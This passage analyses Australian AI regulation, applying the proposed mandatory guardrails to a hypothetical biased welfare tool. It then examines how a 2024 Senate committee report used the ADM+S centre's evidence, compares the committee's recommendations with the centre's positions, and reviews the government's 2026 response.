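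The guardrails would apply earlier. The data guardrail requires training data to be representative and fit for purpose, and organisations must check it for biases and document where it came from. Before the tool flagged anybody, someone would have had to ask whom the agency had investigated in the past. The guardrail also covers data quality, which the centre had criticised the government's 2023 discussion paper for leaving out.

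Under the guardrail on transparency in the supply chain, the vendor would have to tell the agency about the training data, the main design decisions and the tool's known limits, with some protection for trade secrets. The agency would have to report serious failures back to the vendor. This exchange matters because the agency may be unable to inspect the model, and the vendor cannot see what happens to the people the tool flags.

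Human oversight is less dependable than it looks. An officer who reviews a tool's estimates needs the skill to interpret them and the power to reject them. If the officer has 200 files to clear in a day, they may approve nearly every flag, and the agency can still say that a person made each decision. The centre warned in 2023 that adding a human can make a system's problems worse or harder to see.

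The agency would also have to tell the woman that AI had informed a decision about her, even though an officer made it. A narrower duty begins on 10 December 2026, when bodies covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people (Neely, 2026, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*). She would not learn from such a policy that a program had flagged her own file. If she were notified individually, she could use the last of the relevant guardrails, which requires an internal complaints process, a person responsible for it, and enough information to make a challenge worthwhile.

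Together these duties give the agency several chances to find the bias before it harms 2,000 people. But they set no limit on wrong flags, so the agency could follow every process, conclude that one wrong flag in five was tolerable, and keep using the tool.

The guardrails also apply in this example only because the tool is AI. They would not cover a fixed formula, however much harm it did. This matters in Australia because Robodebt, the government scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, used simple income averaging. ADM+S's *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025) reports that the centre's researchers later urged the government to cover all technical systems in the public sector and to set up an independent body to monitor them, which an AI Act alone would not have done.

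### Could existing laws do the job?

In their *Dissenting report*, Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds would accept an AI Act only as a "last resort", to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They feared an Act would harm productivity when productivity growth was close to nil, and cited business groups that pointed to the privacy, consumer and corporations laws already in force. Yet they also quoted the department's finding that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur", and attacked the government for doing nothing about it. They therefore agreed with the centre that existing laws fell short, but disagreed about the remedy.

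The Productivity Commission reached a firmer conclusion, holding that its tests for new regulation ruled out an AI Act. Officials should first ask whether existing law deals with a risk, then whether they could clarify or amend that law, and consider new regulation only if its benefits would exceed its costs. Courts would have to interpret a new law in fields as different as competition and health care, and a ruling in one might not carry over to another. Businesses already know how courts read the older laws. The commission added that the government can fund regulators if they lack the staff to deal with AI.

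Online safety law supports the commission's view. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, used an existing Act to register a code for search engines, which took effect in March 2024 and covers their generative AI features. A standard registered that June places duties on the riskiest consumer generative AI services and on platforms that distribute open-source models. These rules are preventive, and some apply well up the supply chain. But they concern the most seriously harmful online material and would not address a biased welfare tool.

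Much depends on what the senators meant by a gap that amendments cannot fill. A practical test is how many laws Parliament would have to amend, and how long that would take. A literal reading would rule out any AI Act, because Parliament can amend almost any law. Under the practical test, one change to social security law might be enough to require notice and a proper review from the welfare agency. The vendor would be harder to cover by amendment. If it sells similar tools to banks and insurers, Parliament would have to write its duties into the law governing each customer, or find another law that applies to the vendor directly.

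In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), favours amending existing laws, with or without framework legislation, because responsibilities would then be clearer and overlap less. But ASIC partly accepts the centre's point, recognising that an AI Act might regulate the supply chain more efficiently.

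The centre proposes exempting some heavily regulated sectors from the Act to avoid overlap. This would work best where a sector's own law already covers both the product and its maker, as with a purpose-built medical device. Responsibility would be less clear when a hospital uses a device that runs on a general-purpose model. The device's maker would answer to the medical regulator, the model's developer might answer to the AI regulator, and the two regulators would have to agree on who investigates a wrong diagnosis by the device.

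## How the committee's final report used the centre's evidence

In November 2024 the committee recommended an AI Act for the whole economy, as the centre had done the month before. A committee can cite evidence without adopting it, or agree with a submission it never mentions, so neither footnotes nor matching recommendations show that the centre's evidence changed the outcome. Showing that would require something more, such as a senator's acknowledgement, a draft that changed after the evidence came in, or a recommendation built on an idea that nobody else had put to the committee.

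### Where the committee cited the centre

The final report's chapter on ADM cites Submission 146 in eight footnotes and Thomas's oral evidence in a ninth, a "see also" note on anti-discrimination law. The eight footnotes cover ADM in New South Wales, the causes of bias and the difficulty of correcting it, the liability of companies that build foundation models, Canada's directive, and Europe's reliance on technical standards. The chapter cites the Law Council of Australia in nearly twice as many footnotes.

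All nine footnotes are in the part of the chapter that describes the evidence. The committee does not name the centre or any other submitter when it gives its own view at the end.

The committee's chapters on regulation, industry and work draw on the centre much less. *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* refers to the centre once, in a footnote. *Developing the AI industry in Australia* doesn't refer to it at all. The centre had argued for sovereign AI capability, but the committee lists seven other submissions as examples of that argument. In *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, the committee relies on unions, employers, health bodies and the creative industries.

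The committee did not use some of the centre's evidence that would have supported its argument. To show how little AI companies disclose, it cited a Stanford University index that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of 49 out of 100 for transparency, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. The centre's researchers had found the same lack of disclosure in their Australian work on search and advertising, but the committee did not mention that work in its chapter on regulation.

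### How accurately the committee reported the evidence

The committee quoted the centre correctly on where bias comes from. Its summaries are looser, and one citation is wrong.

The incorrect citation is in a footnote in the chapter on regulation. The committee wrote that several participants supported an AI oversight body, such as an AI safety institute, with functions that included evaluating models, and it cited Submission 146 as an example. In the passage cited, Weatherall and colleagues only urge Australia to invest in research and join foreign work on AI safety. The centre proposed a central AI body that October in its guardrails submission, which went to the department rather than the committee.

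The committee reported that the centre found the Canadian directive an appealing blueprint for AI regulation in Australia, but left out an important qualification, the words "a first step". Without them, the centre appears to propose a set of procedures for government agencies as its model for all AI regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the AI Act the centre asked for five months later. The committee also made the centre's criticism of the directive sound stronger. The centre had found "few mechanisms" in it that directly prohibit harmful uses or outcomes, and the committee reported this as an "absence of prohibitions".

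On European standards, the centre questioned the legitimacy and expertise of standards bodies, but the committee reported this as a different objection, that standards might not be effective in preventing harmful outcomes. Better drafting might make a standard more effective, but it would not justify letting an industry body decide how much risk is acceptable in policing.

The committee reported the centre's questions about product liability more fairly, as a suggestion that the law "may need" to expand. This wording keeps most of the centre's uncertainty.

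The report's omissions affect the centre's main argument more than its paraphrases do. On bias, the committee used the centre's evidence to balance the more optimistic evidence of Anton van den Hengel and Monash University. It quoted the centre's doubts about technical fixes but left out the systems approach that followed, so a reader would not learn what the centre wanted regulators to do instead. In its conclusions, the committee did not resolve the disagreement and relied on transparency to expose bias.

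The committee treated the New South Wales research similarly, judging the findings on the use of ADM "likely to be broadly applicable to all Australian governments". The centre had not claimed this, and most of the state's public bodies had not taken part in its survey. The inference is a reasonable guess about how common ADM is. But the committee left out the finding that responsibility for these systems was often unclear, which was the centre's best evidence for the systems approach.

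That finding would also have been useful at the federal level. In August 2024, the Attorney-General's Department told the senators that it had not yet comprehensively audited the federal government's use of automated decision-making. The committee recorded the answer but did not recommend an audit.

### The recommendations compared

The committee made 13 recommendations. The table compares each one with the centre's position, where the centre stated one. It ends with three proposals from the centre that have no counterpart among the 13.

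| No. | The committee's recommendation | The centre's position | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dedicated AI law for the whole economy | An AI Act (guardrails submission only) | Agreement |
| 2 | Define high-risk uses by principles, with a non-exhaustive list | Let disallowable instruments change what counts as high-risk | Partial |
| 3 | Put general-purpose models on the high-risk list | Use an easily updated rule to decide which general-purpose models to cover | Partial |
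| 4 | More support for sovereign AI, focused on existing strengths and First Nations perspectives | More investment in sovereign AI, working with partner countries | Partial |
| 5–7 | Count AI that affects workers' rights as high-risk, apply work safety law to AI, and consult workers and employers | Prepare the workforce; no specific workplace rules | Absent from the centre's evidence |
| 8–10 | Consult creative workers, make developers disclose and pay for copyrighted training data, and find a way to pay creators for AI outputs | Existing law deals poorly with unfair gains from copyrighted data; no remedy proposed | Partial |
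| 11 | Privacy Act reforms, including a right to information about significant automated decisions | Reforms of this kind have been too slow | Agreement |
| 12 | A consistent legal framework for ADM in government services, and a body to monitor it | Regulate government AI; a central AI body (guardrails submission only) | Partial |
| 13 | Sustainable growth of AI infrastructure | Update environmental and planning laws; common standards for logging AI's impact | Partial |
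| None | | A central AI body with a role beyond government | Absent from the recommendations |
| None | | Investment in AI safety research | Absent from the recommendations |
| None | | Rethinking the liability of companies that build models | Absent from the recommendations |

The committee agreed with the centre on an AI Act, though it was less decided than its recommendation suggests. In its chapter on regulation, it rejected only the option of relying on amendments to existing laws, and it also saw merit in framework legislation. It preferred an Act because it feared that some rights would "fall through the cracks" if Parliament reformed one area at a time, and because Parliament would have to keep updating many separate laws as the technology changed. It accepted that an Act could duplicate existing duties.

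The committee did not adopt the centre's proposal to keep the rules current through disallowable instruments. The committee's non-exhaustive list would let the law cover unforeseen uses, but the committee did not specify who would add to the list or how.

The committee went further than the centre on general-purpose models, for reasons of its own. It was angry with Meta, Amazon and Google. Senators gave Google a list of 28 of its products and services and asked which had supplied user data for training AI. The company replied that it trained its models only on publicly available data. The committee cited such answers, the companies' market power and what it called the "theft" of copyrighted work. It argued that firms able to afford these models could afford to comply with the rules. That is true of the three companies, but the recommendation covers all general-purpose models, including small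 ones from developers with far less money. The centre's updatable rule could have distinguished these small models from those of the large companies.

The centre had given no cost for sovereign AI, but CSIRO, the national science agency, had. According to the Parliament of Australia's chapter on industry, CSIRO put the computing hardware for a model like OpenAI's at about $563 million, and the total at close to $1 billion. Adapting an existing model would cost roughly $100 million. The committee concluded that the government should support specialised models and applications rather than a general-purpose model of its own. This conclusion overlaps with the centre's position, since one of the centre's researchers had suggested starting with a model for education.

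The committee did not expressly recommend a general AI regulator. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted an AI commissioner, and the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch wanted a regulator that could impose fines and order companies to retrain faulty systems. The committee described both proposals in its ADM chapter but did not adopt them. The body in recommendation 12 would monitor automated decisions in government services and have no role in the private sector. But the committee asked for a law "in line with Option 3" of the Proposals Paper, which included an independent regulator, either new or existing. The request therefore implies a regulator, but the committee left its form to the government.

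The committee's last recommendation followed a chapter on the environment. The Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on the environment* covers the whole life of an AI system, from training a model to replacing the equipment it runs on, as the centre's account had done. The committee did not recommend the centre's proposal to treat environmental harm as a matter of AI safety.

### Other routes to an AI Act

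Submission 146 did not ask for a standalone Act, so its request cannot have been the source of the committee's main recommendation. The Regional Universities Network and the Human Rights Law Centre did ask for one, and both favoured a law similar to the European Union's.

The centre sent its guardrails submission to the department, but the senators could still have read it. When they explain why they rejected the first option, they refer to "many submitters to the consultation process" and name the Law Council and the Tech Council of Australia as supporters of combining principles with a list. They do not name the centre, whose submission was one of more than 300.

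Three members of the government's temporary expert group had ties to ADM+S. According to the Parliament of Australia, the group's task included considering a definition of high risk and options for guardrails and regulatory mechanisms. The committee relied on the resulting Proposals Paper in making its first three recommendations. People from the centre may therefore have influenced the report indirectly, even if the committee did not rely on anything the centre sent it. But the department left the choice between the three legal routes open, so the group's advice would not explain why the committee chose an AI Act.

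Recommendations based on the centre's more distinctive ideas would be better evidence of its influence, because fewer other people were proposing those ideas. The clearest examples of such ideas are the systems approach and the use of disallowable instruments, but the committee recommended neither.

### The government's response

The committee's report had support from within the governing party. The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists six members, two of whom were Labor senators, including the chair, Tony Sheldon. Only the Coalition members, McGrath and Reynolds, wrote a dissenting report.

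The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after the committee reported. It grouped the recommendations by theme and did not state which ones it accepted. Its position on the AI Act is still clear enough, because it said regulation would "continue to build on" existing law, including privacy, consumer, workplace and anti-discrimination law. It presented the response as part of the same approach as its National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025.

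In its response, the government did not mention the mandatory guardrails or promise the domain-specific approach, the most modest of the three options in the Proposals Paper. It instead listed particular measures, such as a planned duty of care for online platforms and a review of work safety law. In January 2024 it had found that the existing framework did not deal adequately with the risks of AI. By April 2026 it was describing the same framework as "robust", while accepting that regulation had to keep pace with the technology.

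The government set up an Australian AI Safety Institute, with $29.8 million over four years. The institute will test frontier models, advise ministers and regulators, and work with similar bodies abroad, but it "will not be a regulator". This is close to what the centre wanted in May 2024. However, other submitters asked for an institute outright and the centre did not, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the centre was responsible.

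The Australian Government moved more slowly on automated decisions than the committee had wanted. The Attorney-General's Department was still developing a legal framework for ADM in government services. The framework will apply whether or not a system uses AI, as the centre's researchers had urged. The government repeated that it had accepted the Robodebt royal commission's call for a body to monitor automated decisions, but gave no details of the body.

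The government also seems to have retreated on the right to an explanation. In September 2023 it had agreed to let people request meaningful information about how significant automated decisions are made, and the committee asked it to carry this out. By April 2026 it was only "considering" the proposal, as part of its work on government services. If the right covers only those services, someone refused a loan by a bank's software would not have it. The new duty about privacy policies covers private companies, but it would not give that person the right to an explanation.

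The government responded to the other recommendations mostly by listing programmes. On sovereign AI, it cited $1 billion for critical technologies, including AI, and new funding rounds for partnerships between businesses and researchers. On data centres, it was working with the states on voluntary principles, which would be weaker than the changes to environmental law the centre had proposed. It ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, but did not commit to making developers disclose what they train on.

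In August 2026 Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on AI. In November, after the Medicare portal was breached, the prime minister announced mandatory standards for frontier AI companies. The 2024 guardrails would also have applied to banks, employers and government agencies that use high-risk AI.
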